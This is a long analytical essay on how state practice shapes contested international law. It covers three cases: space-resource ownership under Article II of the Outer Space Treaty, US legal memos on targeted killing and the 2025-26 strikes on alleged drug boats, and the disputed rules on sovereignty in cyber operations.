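Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon or any other part of outer space, whether a state claims sovereignty there, uses or occupies the place, or tries some other method. It does not mention extracted ice or minerals, so it is unclear whether those who extract them may keep them.

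Supporters of mining compare the Moon to the high seas, which no state can own but where fishing crews own what they catch. They can also point to the Apollo missions, which brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, and to the Soviet probes that returned about 300 grams. Each government treated its samples as its own, and other states did not object. Critics answer that small scientific samples are a poor precedent for an industry. If a state licenses a company to remove all the ice from a crater, it has arguably appropriated what made the crater valuable. Critics also rely on Article I, under which the use of space must be for the benefit and in the interests of all countries. *Space Mining in Practice*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, describes the legality of space mining as highly controversial among states and experts.

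The United States passed the first national law on space resources in 2015. It entitles US citizens to own, transport and sell the resources they recover, subject to the country's international obligations, and it disclaims any US sovereignty over a celestial body. Congress thus affirmed the ban on appropriation but read it narrowly. Luxembourg followed in 2017 with a statute declaring that space resources can be owned. The United Arab Emirates passed a law in 2019 that provides for permits to exploit them, and Japan in 2021 gave licensed companies ownership of what they extract. More national laws on space business are appearing. Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* discusses one of them, an Italian statute from June 2025.

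No company was about to start mining when the first of these laws passed. *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law?*, a post on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, put robotic mining at least 20 to 25 years away. But companies had to raise money long before they could mine, and investors wanted to know whether the companies would own what they extracted. The ESIL essay cites an estimate that the ten most cost-effective asteroids could yield a profit of $1.5 trillion. The lawyer Brian Israel, in *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, thinks the US law matters less for its content than as a sign of change in how space law is made and by whom. A legislature that wants to reassure investors can pass a statute much faster than a hundred governments can negotiate a treaty.

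### Buying a little soil to make a precedent

NASA then tried to create some practice. In 2020 it offered to buy between 50 and 500 grams of lunar soil from private companies. A company would scoop up the soil, send NASA pictures of it, and transfer ownership while the soil was still on the Moon. NASA selected four bids totaling $25,001, including a $1 bid from Lunar Outpost of Colorado. Jim Bridenstine, who led NASA at the time, said openly that the aim was to establish a norm that companies can extract and sell space resources.

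The prices suited that purpose. NASA had little use for a spoonful of soil that it might never collect, but a completed sale would give governments a specific transaction to accept or protest. The sale would also be so small that protesting it might look petty. The companies, however, had trouble delivering. One of the four went bankrupt in 2022. The Japanese company ispace, whose Japanese and European arms held two of the contracts, lost a lander in 2023 and its RESILIENCE lander in June 2025. *Moon mining is getting closer to reality* still treats the second failure as a step toward commercial mining. Lunar Outpost's rover reached the surface in March 2025, but its lander fell on its side and the rover never got out. By mid-2025, the contracts had shown that NASA was willing to buy lunar soil, but nobody had delivered any.

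The Artemis Accords have spread the American reading much further. The United States and seven partners signed these political commitments on civil space exploration in October 2020. In Section 10, the signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II, and say that extraction should comply with the treaty. The number of signatories reached 61 in April 2026 and 67 in May, and Vietnam became the 78th in October (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

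Signing the Accords commits a country to little, though, because they are not legally binding. Many signatories have no plans to mine anything, and some may have joined to work with NASA without giving much thought to Article II. The word "inherently" also leaves room for disagreement. A government can agree that taking a scoop of soil is not national appropriation and still object when one country's companies take most of the accessible ice.

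### The objections

Russia criticized the US law early on and has continued to object. In April 2020 President Donald Trump signed an order stating that the United States does not view space as a global commons. A senior official of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, compared the policy to the colonial seizure of territory. At the UN legal subcommittee's session in April 2026, Russia called for unified international solutions through the UN space committee, according to the UN transcript. Iran (2026) told the same session that the extraction and use of space resources should stay within the established framework of space law. The United States told the session that no further binding agreements were needed.

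The Moon Agreement of 1979 already offers a more restrictive answer. It calls the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and forbids anyone to own resources "in place." Its parties must set up an international regime for mining once it is about to become feasible. But fewer than 20 states belong to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Trump's 2020 order instructed US diplomats to object to any attempt to treat the agreement as customary law.

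Both supporters and opponents of space mining can use the Moon Agreement to argue their case. Supporters argue that states wouldn't have needed a new treaty if the Outer Space Treaty already banned ownership of resources, and that the new treaty's ban on owning resources "in place" seems to allow ownership after removal. Opponents reply that states wrote the new treaty because the old one had not given permission to mine. Several countries, including Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands, belong to the Moon Agreement and have also signed the Artemis Accords, so they seem to think the two are compatible. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in 2022 and then withdrew from the Moon Agreement.

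*Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (Oosterveld and Campbell, 2021) explains that the UN committee held informal consultations on space resources in 2021 because plans for extraction were developing faster than the law. The committee then created a working group. The United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) shows how much the members disagreed. Its first part contains principles on which there seemed to be a general common understanding, including the ban on national appropriation, and its second part contains provisions without that support. One of these provisions uses the Accords' wording that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation."

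The second part also contains provisions that opponents of the American approach might want, such as rules for sharing benefits fairly among states and an international mechanism to license mining. It includes temporary safety zones around mining sites too. The United States and its partners support such zones in the Accords to avoid accidents, but a zone around the best ice deposit could keep everyone else away from it. So the working group had agreed on the old rule but not on the main applications that either side wanted. The extraction clause still lacked a common understanding that October, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

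In April 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland, said it was working toward consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations transcript. A new draft that September combined or removed some of the earlier alternatives. In *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, Ünüvar (2026) sees agreement emerging around some of the draft's wording and thinks the principles could become the foundation of space resources law. The principles will not be binding, and governments are still negotiating them. The group planned six meetings before the legal subcommittee's session in April 2027.

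### Do the laws and the Accords change the treaty's meaning?

Subsequent practice has to establish that the parties agree on what their treaty means. The Outer Space Treaty has more than 110 parties, and they do not agree about mining. The national laws and Section 10 are good evidence of how particular governments read Article II, and a court could consult them as a supplementary aid. But 78 signatures cannot commit the states that refused to sign, and Russia has objected, so its consent cannot be inferred from silence. The UN draft especially weakens any claim of agreement, because its author listed the key sentence among those that lacked a common understanding.

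The argument from custom is not much better, because the practice so far consists mostly of statutes and promises to buy space resources. Some countries without landers also have a special interest. A country that depends on metal exports could lose income if asteroid mining lowered prices, and one that hopes to reach the Moon in 2050 might find the best sites already mined out.

The Accords can still have legal effects among the states that signed them. A signatory would find it awkward to accuse another of appropriation merely for extracting resources. If objecting governments stopped protesting while mining went ahead in public, their silence could begin to count as acceptance. And if the UN principles included the extraction clause by consensus, the United States would have better evidence of agreement than all the national laws provide, even though the principles would not be binding.

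### Why overflight settled and mining did not

The two powers that could launch satellites in the 1960s both wanted to fly them over other countries. Moscow's objections to overflight faded as its own reconnaissance program grew, because a ban would have restricted Soviet satellites too. Free passage also deprived countries without satellites of little. Sputnik crossed a hundred countries without using up an orbit that they needed. Mining in space is more competitive, since two companies cannot both take the same ice, and whoever arrives early can leave less for others. Governments that expect to arrive late therefore have good reason to resist a first-come, first-served rule.

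With Sputnik, governments were also responding to something that had already happened. In the mining dispute, they have mostly been responding to statutes and declarations, which are easy to oppose because a diplomat can reject a sentence in a UN draft without having to decide what to do about a working mine.

The number of governments involved also matters. Two superpowers could settle most of the overflight question between themselves, and other countries had little ability to stop them. Many more governments disagree about mining, and the UN committee discussing it works by consensus, so a few determined members can keep a clause out of the text for years. While opponents of overflight in 1957 would have had to organize after the launch, opponents of mining have had since 2015 to prepare and already have the Moon Agreement, a working group and a set of rival proposals.

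The comparison is a little unfair to the American strategy, because the overflight dispute started with an actual flight and commercial mining has not yet begun. Countries' positions could change once mining starts. China has already brought home lunar samples and plans a research station with Russia near the Moon's south pole. If the two countries use lunar ice to supply it, they will need a reading of Article II that allows this, just as the Soviet Union needed free passage once it had its own spy satellites.

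## What did government legal memos do to the limits on targeted killing?

Targeted killing is a state's deliberate killing of a chosen person who is not in its custody. Bode notes that before September 11, 2001, most states, including the United States, publicly condemned the practice, and states that carried it out did not admit it. The United States has since become one of its main users. The space mining statutes were public, but much of the legal reasoning behind these killings was in memos that the US government kept secret for years.

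### The limits on killing abroad

A state that kills someone in another country has to satisfy two sets of rules, one protecting the country and one protecting the person.

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 preserves their right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Many lawyers think a state may also act when an attack is imminent. The classic test for imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

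Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the attack. The UN Security Council affirmed the right of self-defense after the September 11 attacks, which suggested that an attack by a terrorist group could trigger the right. But in 2004 the International Court of Justice described the right as one that applies when one state attacks another. This question does not arise if the government of the country where the strike takes place consents to it.

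During an armed conflict, a state may kill enemy fighters without warning, even in their sleep, but outside one, human rights law allows officials to kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. In the *Tadić* case (1995), a UN tribunal held that an armed conflict with a non-state group requires "protracted armed violence" between a government and an organized group. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules of armed conflict still apply to a fighter who moves to a country where nobody is fighting.

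Although drones did not change these rules, they let a state watch a house for days and then strike it without risking a pilot. As a result, cases that lawyers had rarely needed to resolve became common.

### From condemnation to open practice

In November 2000, early in the second Palestinian uprising, an Israeli helicopter fired missiles at the car of Hussein Abayat, a militant leader near Bethlehem. Israel had killed opponents before, but this time it openly claimed the attack, and it later defended such killings as a policy. In July 2001 the US ambassador, Martin Indyk, said on Israeli television that the United States opposed them as "extrajudicial killings."

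On November 3, 2002, a CIA drone killed six men in a car in Yemen, including Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, a suspect in the bombing of the warship USS *Cole*. It was the first US drone strike outside a recognized battlefield. Yemen's government had agreed to the operation on its territory, so the main legal question was whether the United States could lawfully kill the men. Asma Jahangir, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, called the strike a clear case of extrajudicial killing. The US government replied that it was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and that military operations in that conflict fell outside Jahangir's mandate.

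Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the country's targeted killing policy in December 2006. The court accepted that Israel was in an armed conflict with Palestinian armed groups but treated the groups' members as civilians, who lose their protection only "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. It read this exception broadly, holding that people who plan attacks or send others to carry them out take a direct part, and that a member who commits one attack after another does not regain protection by resting in between. The court did not count selling a group food or giving it money as taking a direct part.

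The court also ruled that the army needs strong evidence of the target's identity and role, that it must arrest the person if feasible, that the expected harm to bystanders must not be excessive, and that an independent investigation must follow each attack. The judges refused to declare targeted killing always lawful or always unlawful. Israel's own court had therefore accepted much of the government's reading, but with limits that a judge could enforce.

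The US government gave its fullest early public account of the legal case for its drone strikes in March 2010, when Harold Koh told the American Society of International Law that the strikes complied with the law. Koh said officials considered how imminent the threat was and whether the other state involved was willing and able to suppress it.

Four months later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the president and federal agencies on the law, completed a memo on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda figure in Yemen. A drone reportedly killed al-Awlaki in September 2011, and NBC News obtained an unsigned summary of the government's legal position in February 2013 (Crook, 2013, *U.S. Department of Justice 'White Paper' addresses legal basis*). The Justice Department then released a nearly identical version dated November 8, 2011. A court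 released much of the original memo, with redactions, in June 2014, so other governments could read the reasoning only four years after they heard the conclusions in a speech.

### How the white paper redefined "imminent"

The leaked summary, which became known as the white paper, is the Department of Justice's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011). It covers a strike outside an area of active hostilities on a US citizen who is a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an associated force. It concludes that such a strike would be lawful if an informed, high-level official had determined that the person posed an imminent threat of violent attack against the United States, capture was infeasible, and the operation followed the law of war.

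The first condition sounds like Webster's formula, but the lawyers removed most of its urgency. They first dropped the requirement for clear evidence that a specific attack would happen in the immediate future, arguing that if the government had to wait until preparations for an attack like September 11 were complete, it would not have enough time to stop it.

The memos then shifted attention to the government's "window of opportunity." Al-Qaeda's leaders may disappear as an attack approaches, so the United States may have only a short time to strike successfully and with fewer civilian deaths. An official could therefore find a threat imminent because the chance to kill the person was about to pass, even if their next attack was months away.

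The lawyers also told officials to assume that some of the group's members plot continually and that the group would attack regularly if it could. Officials were also to assume that the US government may not know about every plot, so it cannot be confident that no attack is about to occur. Under this last assumption, a lack of intelligence about a plot can support a strike, just as intelligence that reveals one does, because the plot may be hidden.

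Under these assumptions, an operational leader who is personally and continually involved in planning attacks poses an imminent threat because of that role, whatever the state of any particular plan. The lawyers added a presumption for people whose current activities are unclear. If someone was recently involved in activities that posed an imminent threat, and there is no evidence that they have renounced or abandoned those activities, their involvement in al-Qaeda's campaign supports the conclusion that they still pose one. The lawyers did not define "recently," and it is hard to see how someone in hiding could prove to the US government that they had quit.

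Suppose a planner helped with a failed bombing in March, and a drone finds the planner at a farmhouse in August. Nobody knows of a current plot. Under Webster's formula, the United States would have to keep watching or seek an arrest. Under the white paper, an official could call the threat imminent because the planner was active in March, has not renounced al-Qaeda, and might be impossible to find again.

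The requirement that capture be infeasible would not necessarily prevent the strike. Capture is infeasible if US forces cannot carry it out during the window of opportunity, or if the host country refuses to allow it. The lawyers separately accepted strikes without the host's consent if the United States determined that the host was "unable or unwilling" to suppress the threat. A host's refusal to allow a capture could therefore help satisfy one condition for killing the person and give the United States evidence that the host was unwilling to act.

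There is a good argument for relaxing the older formula, because Webster was writing about a raid on a ship, and a bomber who hides among civilians may give no visible warning. The lawyers also cited Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, who told the House of Lords in 2004 that the meaning of imminence would develop to meet new threats. But Goldsmith spoke of evidence of "further imminent attacks" and allowed uncertainty only about where and in what form they would come, while the American lawyers also allowed uncertainty about when.

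Defenders of the white paper can also fairly point out that the law of war does not require an imminent threat before a state kills an enemy fighter. The three conditions come from the white paper's analysis of what the Constitution requires before the government kills a U.S. citizen, so they arguably gave al-Awlaki more protection than a foreign fighter would have had. But the white paper also called killing someone who poses an imminent threat "a lawful act of national self defense," so its looser definition of imminence could weaken the Charter's limit as well.

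### What a memo does inside a government

The al-Awlaki memo was mainly about whether American officials would be committing murder. The legal analysis in the court-released part of the Department of Justice's *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (2010) begins with a statute that makes it a crime for one American to kill another abroad. According to the white paper, the statute covers only "unlawful" killings, and a killing by an official with proper public authority is not unlawful if it follows the law of war. The government's lawyers therefore had to interpret international law to tell their colleagues whether they risked prosecution.

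A memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has an influence that a law professor's article lacks. Officials generally treat OLC opinions as binding within the executive branch, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's case page *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. An official who relies on one can expect some protection, because the Justice Department would find it awkward to prosecute someone for following its own advice. A contested reading of international law can therefore become the working rule for a whole government even if no other government accepts it.

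Courts rarely test these readings. Al-Awlaki's father sued in 2010 to stop the government from killing his son, and a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the killing would be lawful. The white paper likewise concluded that there was "no appropriate judicial forum" for the constitutional questions. This left the executive branch to judge its own compliance, whereas Israel's court had required an independent investigation.

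Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. It took VICE News a long lawsuit to obtain a second white paper, about the CIA's authority to kill an American in Yemen, and the 22 pages were heavily redacted. Legal scholars and foreign governments cannot object to a memo they have not seen. The speeches by Koh and other officials therefore counted for more than the memos as evidence of custom.

Memos also supply material for later memos. The white paper acknowledged that little precedent addressed how far a conflict with a group like al-Qaeda extends geographically. It filled the gap partly with the US government's own statements, including a State Department lawyer's 1970 defense of attacks in Cambodia, a US submission in the *Tadić* case, and a speech by President Barack Obama's counterterrorism adviser. It also reported finding no authority for a rule that hostilities must become intense in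 each new country before the law of war applies there. Critics of the American position had relied on the *Tadić* test for that rule. The white paper treated the lack of a clear prohibition as a reason to think the strike was allowed, much as the Lotus principle would suggest.

The lawyers limited their conclusion to one set of facts that would satisfy the law, and did not try to identify the minimum requirements for a lawful strike. But a later lawyer can borrow their broad definition of a threat and loose geographic limits without the facts that made them seem reasonable.

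### What other governments did with the readings

On August 21, 2015, a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen and Islamic State fighter, in Syria. Parliament had not yet authorized military action there. Prime Minister David Cameron told the House of Commons that Khan had been planning attacks in Britain. The government reported the strike to the UN Security Council under Article 51 but refused to publish the attorney general's advice.

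A parliamentary committee pressed the British government to explain what it meant by an imminent threat. In January 2017 the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, adopted a list of factors that Daniel Bethlehem, a former Foreign Office lawyer, had published in 2012. The factors include how soon and how likely an attack is, whether it is part of a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. Australia's attorney general endorsed the same approach that April.

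It is hard to say that the US memos caused the British position, even though two allies appear to have followed the American lead and the last factor resembles the white paper's window of opportunity. Britain had argued for a flexible idea of imminence in 2004, and the American lawyers had cited that argument, so the two governments seem to have borrowed from each other.

Governments stated their views on the "unwilling or unable" test more openly. *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, a survey by Deeks and Elena Chachko, describes the test as a rule for attacks by non-state groups. If a group has launched an armed attack on a state from another country, and that country is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat, the victim state may use force there without that country's consent. The survey found that a growing number of states accepted the test.

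Many of the statements came from the campaign against Islamic State in Syria, because Article 51 requires states to report acts of self-defense to the Security Council. The United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey told the Council in 2014 and 2015 that Syria was unwilling or unable to stop the group. Germany and Belgium argued more narrowly that Syria had lost control of the territory Islamic State held. That argument would not justify a strike in a country whose government controlled the territory but would not cooperate.

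By late 2016, about a dozen governments had endorsed the test explicitly or implicitly. A handful had rejected it outright, including Syria, Cuba, Ecuador and Venezuela. More than 160 of the UN's 193 members had taken no clear position. Mexico and Brazil have since spoken against the test in UN debates.

Counting the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, changes the result a great deal. The movement has repeatedly declared that Article 51 is restrictive and that states should not reinterpret it. Opponents of the test treat this as 120 objections. Supporters reply that the declarations do not mention the test by name and that members do not always act on them. Iran, a member, is among the states that Bode lists as regularly carrying out targeted killings.

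The silence of the other governments is weak evidence of acceptance. A strike in Syria did not affect most of them directly, so they had no particular reason to protest. The reactions of countries where strikes took place should count for more, but they are also hard to interpret. Yemen consented to American strikes, so the strikes there cannot show that consent is unnecessary. Pakistan protested in public while some of its officials reportedly cooperated in private.

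Targeted killing has remained unusual. Bode lists fewer than ten states that use it regularly, with the United States and Israel well ahead of the others. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, gives "expanded imminence" and "unwilling or unable" as examples of terms that still deeply divide states more than twenty years after the September 11 attacks.

### The strikes on alleged drug boats

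In 2025 the US government began using lethal force against people it accused of smuggling drugs by sea. Judge Paul Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), on access to the legal memo behind the campaign, gives the timeline. On July 25, President Donald Trump authorized military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organizations. On August 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered strikes on suspected drug vessels, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. The first strike came on September 2. OLC issued its memo on September 5, although the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes* cites a report that the administration had asked for an opinion in July.

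The campaign spread from the Caribbean to the eastern Pacific. By October 28, 2026, it had killed at least 240 people in more than 70 strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* (2026).

The memo is still secret, but officials and members of Congress have described parts of it. It reportedly treats the strikes as lawful acts in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The Intercept (2025) reported that the memo comes with a list of designated cartels and criminal organizations, and that OLC considers the personnel involved immune from prosecution. Members of Congress read it in November 2025, and one senator called it "broad enough to authorize just about anything."

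Several of these ideas are familiar from the campaign against al-Qaeda. The government again claims to be fighting non-state groups in an armed conflict with no fixed battlefield, and a secret memo again reassures the people who carry out the killings. Hegseth compared the targets to al-Qaeda. Trump's letter reporting the first strike to Congress cited the "inability or unwillingness" of some states in the region to address a continuing threat from their territory. That test had developed in response to armed attacks, but the letter applied it to drug trafficking.

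But the boat strikes would not meet the white paper's conditions. The white paper required a senior official to determine that a particular person posed an imminent threat of violent attack. The military reportedly does not have to know who is on board before it strikes a boat, and smuggling cocaine is not a violent attack in the ordinary sense. Capture was often feasible too, since the US Coast Guard has intercepted drug boats for decades. Congress had also authorized force against those responsible for September 11, but not against the cartels.

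Another memo contains part of the government's argument about who it may kill. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and the Justice Department released a redacted opinion on the operation on January 13 (Pompilio, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*). In a passage about the boat strikes, OLC wrote that the law of armed conflict permits the death of civilians who take a direct part in hostilities "such as by assisting in war-sustaining activities."

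The US military has long claimed a right to attack objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities, and other states have disputed it. The Maduro opinion extended the idea to people. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* rejects this extension because helping to sustain a war is not direct participation in fighting it. Israel's Supreme Court had read direct participation broadly but still excluded people who only gave an armed group money. If smuggling counts because its profits support a cartel, the American reading goes well beyond the Israeli one.

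Legal commentators have mostly been hostile. Another Just Security analysis argues that human rights law applies because there is no armed conflict with the cartels, and that the strikes would be unlawful even under the law of armed conflict. A third Just Security article is written as the advice a military lawyer should have given before the first strike. Harrison (2026), in *The Boat Strikes Aren’t Part of a War. They’re Murder*, calls the strikes summary executions and criticizes Congress for debating war powers and war crimes instead. Conflict experts quoted in The Independent's *‘Just following orders’?* doubt that the memo would protect troops from prosecution under a later administration.

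Governments also objected to these strikes more sharply than they had to most strikes on al-Qaeda. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, called the killings murder, and France's foreign minister said the operations violated international law. Britain reportedly stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats because it did not want to be complicit. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for an end to the strikes. But even governments in the region most affected disagreed, and Trinidad and Tobago's prime minister welcomed the first strike.

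American courts have so far dealt mainly with the memo's secrecy. On September 30, 2026, Judge Engelmayer ruled that the Defense Department had adopted the memo as its "working law," which defeated two of the government's grounds for withholding it. The judge left open whether a privilege for presidential communications still protected the memo and ordered the government to explain who had seen it. On October 27, the judge refused the government's request to withdraw that order. The ACLU was still arguing for the memo's release in late November (Kalmbacher, 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*). The killings themselves could be tested in a separate suit, in which two families from Trinidad and Tobago are seeking redress for relatives who died in a strike (ACLU, 2026, *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale*).

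### Did the memos loosen the law?

Some scholars believe that targeted killing is becoming a new norm, or at least eroding the old norm against assassination. They can point to changes since Indyk's criticism in 2001. Several governments now admit to the practice, Britain and Australia have adopted a flexible idea of imminence, and the UN secretary-general said that justice had been done after Osama bin Laden was killed in 2011. Bode, whose theory of practice separates accepted habits from formal law, thinks that states now agree less on what self-defense means and that the law therefore restrains them less.

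Others think the memos changed American policy while the law stayed disputed. The US government's behavior partly supports this view. In 2013 Obama limited strikes outside active war zones to people who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. Trump dropped that requirement in 2017, and President Joe Biden tightened the rules again in 2022. These presidents were adjusting a policy, and rules that changed with each of them are hard to read as a settled belief about international law.

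The second view describes the law more convincingly. Too few states use targeted killing for it to be a general practice, the "unwilling or unable" test has open opponents, and most governments have not taken a position. The expanded reading of imminence therefore remains disputed. The causal claim is also weak outside the United States, because Israel's open policy and Britain's flexible reading came before the al-Awlaki memo.

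A disputed rule can be almost as useful to a powerful state as a favorable one. The United States does not need other governments to agree that a threat is imminent before it launches a drone. Its officials mainly need to know that their own government considers the strike lawful, and a memo can assure them of that even if most foreign lawyers think the memo is wrong. Problems may come later, when allies withhold intelligence or a new administration reconsiders who deserves protection from prosecution.

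The boat strikes are the best evidence that the earlier readings were hard to contain, but they do not show how much the earlier memos contributed. An administration determined to attack the boats might have found another argument, and this one ignored the limits in the white paper. If the boat memo becomes public, its citations will help show whether it relies on the al-Awlaki memo's reasoning or only uses its vocabulary.

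## Why is the law on cyber operations still disputed after years of practice?

The US government eventually defended its drone strikes in speeches and released some of its memos. It has said much less about breaking into foreign computers, and so have the other governments that do it most. *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities* (Schmitt 2022) lists operations by Russia against Georgia and Ukraine, by Australia, Britain and the United States against Islamic State, and by Israel and Hamas against each other. These operations amount to plenty of practice, but the states behind them have rarely said what law they thought they were following.

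### Stuxnet

In June 2010 a security company in Belarus found a computer worm, later named Stuxnet, that searched for the industrial controllers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about a thousand of them. It also spread to civilian computers in many countries. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm, but neither government has publicly claimed or justified the operation.

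In 1981, Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq for a purpose similar to Stuxnet's. Israel said it had acted in self-defense, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, so anyone studying the law of self-defense can consult both a claim and a response. Stuxnet produced neither, because no government offered a legal argument for others to accept or reject. Iran acknowledged some damage but did not treat the worm as an armed attack. As late as 2019, France's defense ministry observed that no state had ever called a cyberattack on itself an armed attack. The ministry's text appears in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, a page kept by a NATO-accredited research center in Tallinn, Estonia.

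Secret practice cannot create custom, so conduct like this is weak evidence of it. Even after the worm became public, other states could not be sure who was responsible. If the newspaper was right, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether their lawyers thought the sabotage was lawful self-defense or a breach worth committing. A state that refuses to admit an act is also not claiming a right to do it.

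Victims' silence is just as hard to interpret. They may not have noticed the intrusion, or may not want to reveal how they noticed it. Some cannot prove who was responsible, and others carry out similar intrusions themselves. At a UN debate in July 2026, Brazil said that a lack of formal protest "cannot be interpreted as acquiescence," according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

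Governments do talk about some operations. The head of Australia's signals intelligence agency described in a speech how its staff had cut off Islamic State commanders' communications within seconds, from about 11,000 kilometers away, just as coalition forces prepared to attack. But that operation took place during an armed conflict, against an enemy few would defend, so we can infer little from it about what Australia thinks it may lawfully do to another state in peacetime.

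### Lawyers fill the gap

In 1999, the Pentagon assessed how existing law, particularly the law of war, would apply to "information operations" (Visek, 2025, *International Law and Cyberspace*). Russia questioned whether any existing law applied and suggested that states needed a new legal regime.

In September 2012, Harold Koh of the State Department told a conference at US Cyber Command that existing international law applies to cyber operations. He gave examples of operations that would amount to a use of force, such as causing a nuclear plant to melt down or opening a dam above a populated area. He also said states must take other states' sovereignty into account, but he did not explain what that would require of a hacker.

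The Tallinn center had by then invited about 20 legal and technical experts, led by Schmitt, to write a much more detailed text. The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) contained 95 rules, mostly about the use of force and armed conflict. The second edition (2017) had 154 rules and also covered peacetime operations. The experts wrote in a personal capacity, so the manuals are not state practice. No government had offered a legal assessment of Stuxnet, but in the first edition the experts agreed that it was a use of force, though they disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack.

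Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general who had set out a flexible view of imminence the year before, acknowledged in a May 2018 speech that academics had been "quick to fill the gap" while states had "remained relatively quiet" (Wright, 2018, *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*). He then rejected one of the second manual's most important rules.

### Is sovereignty a rule or a principle?

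The second manual's fourth rule forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, meaning its supreme authority over its own territory. Wright said he was not persuaded that the general principle of sovereignty contains any such prohibition. In the British view, the relevant rule is the ban on intervention, under which one state may not coerce another in matters that the other may decide freely, such as its political and economic system. Under this view, an intrusion that involves neither coercion nor force is not unlawful merely because the network is in another state.

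France took the opposite position in September 2019. Its defense ministry declared in a paper that any cyberattack on French digital systems by another state's organs or agents "constitutes a breach of sovereignty," as does any effect they produce on French territory by digital means. In France's view, even a minor attack is a breach, though its seriousness affects how France may respond. In Just Security's *France's Major Statement on International Law and Cyber*, Schmitt called the paper the most significant statement on the subject by any state up to then.

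France and Britain can both cite the same UN text. In 2013 a UN group of government experts agreed that state sovereignty and the "norms and principles that flow from sovereignty" apply to states' use of information technology. France can point out that the text names sovereignty itself, while Britain can reply that states are bound by the norms that flow from it, such as the ban on intervention. The experts probably found it easier to agree on this wording because it was vague enough to support both readings.

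Cases from outside cyberspace favor France. In 1946, after mines damaged two British warships off Albania, the Royal Navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission. The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. By analogy, sending code across a border without permission might also violate sovereignty.

The usual answer is that cyberspace differs from physical domains such as the sea. Israel told the UN debate in 2026 that states should not presume that rules developed for physical domains apply in the same way to cyberspace, because data can cross several jurisdictions instantly and relies on privately owned infrastructure. Suella Braverman, a later British attorney general, made a related point in *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022). She said that legitimate cyber activity crosses borders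 "millions of times a second" and that any prohibition "must be clearly established in international law."

Espionage also poses a problem for the French reading. States have spied on each other for centuries without agreeing that spying is unlawful in itself. A rule against every unauthorized entry would make most electronic spying unlawful, presumably including some of France's own.

The two governments therefore disagree partly about who has the burden of proof. Britain presumes that a state is free to act unless a prohibition is proven, much as the Lotus principle would suggest. For France, an old rule protecting territory already applies, so a state that wants an exception for computers has to show that one exists.

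Even Britain has not always kept to its own distinction. In February 2018, when it blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive attack on Ukraine that spread around the world, a Foreign Office minister said the attack showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty. Three months later Wright said that sovereignty was not a separate rule. The two statements are compatible only if the minister was making a political complaint. An essay published by ESIL calls Britain the "arch sceptic" on this question and explains that, in the British view, sovereignty can be violated only in that political sense.

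### An intrusion that breaks nothing

Suppose hackers from State A's intelligence service steal the password of a clerk at State B's finance ministry. They copy the draft budget and some emails, then leave. Every system keeps working. A month later, someone at the ministry notices the intrusion in a log file and traces it to State A.

Under the French reading, B would probably conclude that A had breached its sovereignty. Nothing was damaged, but the French paper elsewhere lists the confidentiality of data among the things cyber weapons are meant to alter. B could demand that A stop and make amends. It could also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a victim may use to make a wrongdoer comply with the law. For example, B might suspend a payment it owes A under a treaty. Countermeasures must be proportionate and cannot involve force.

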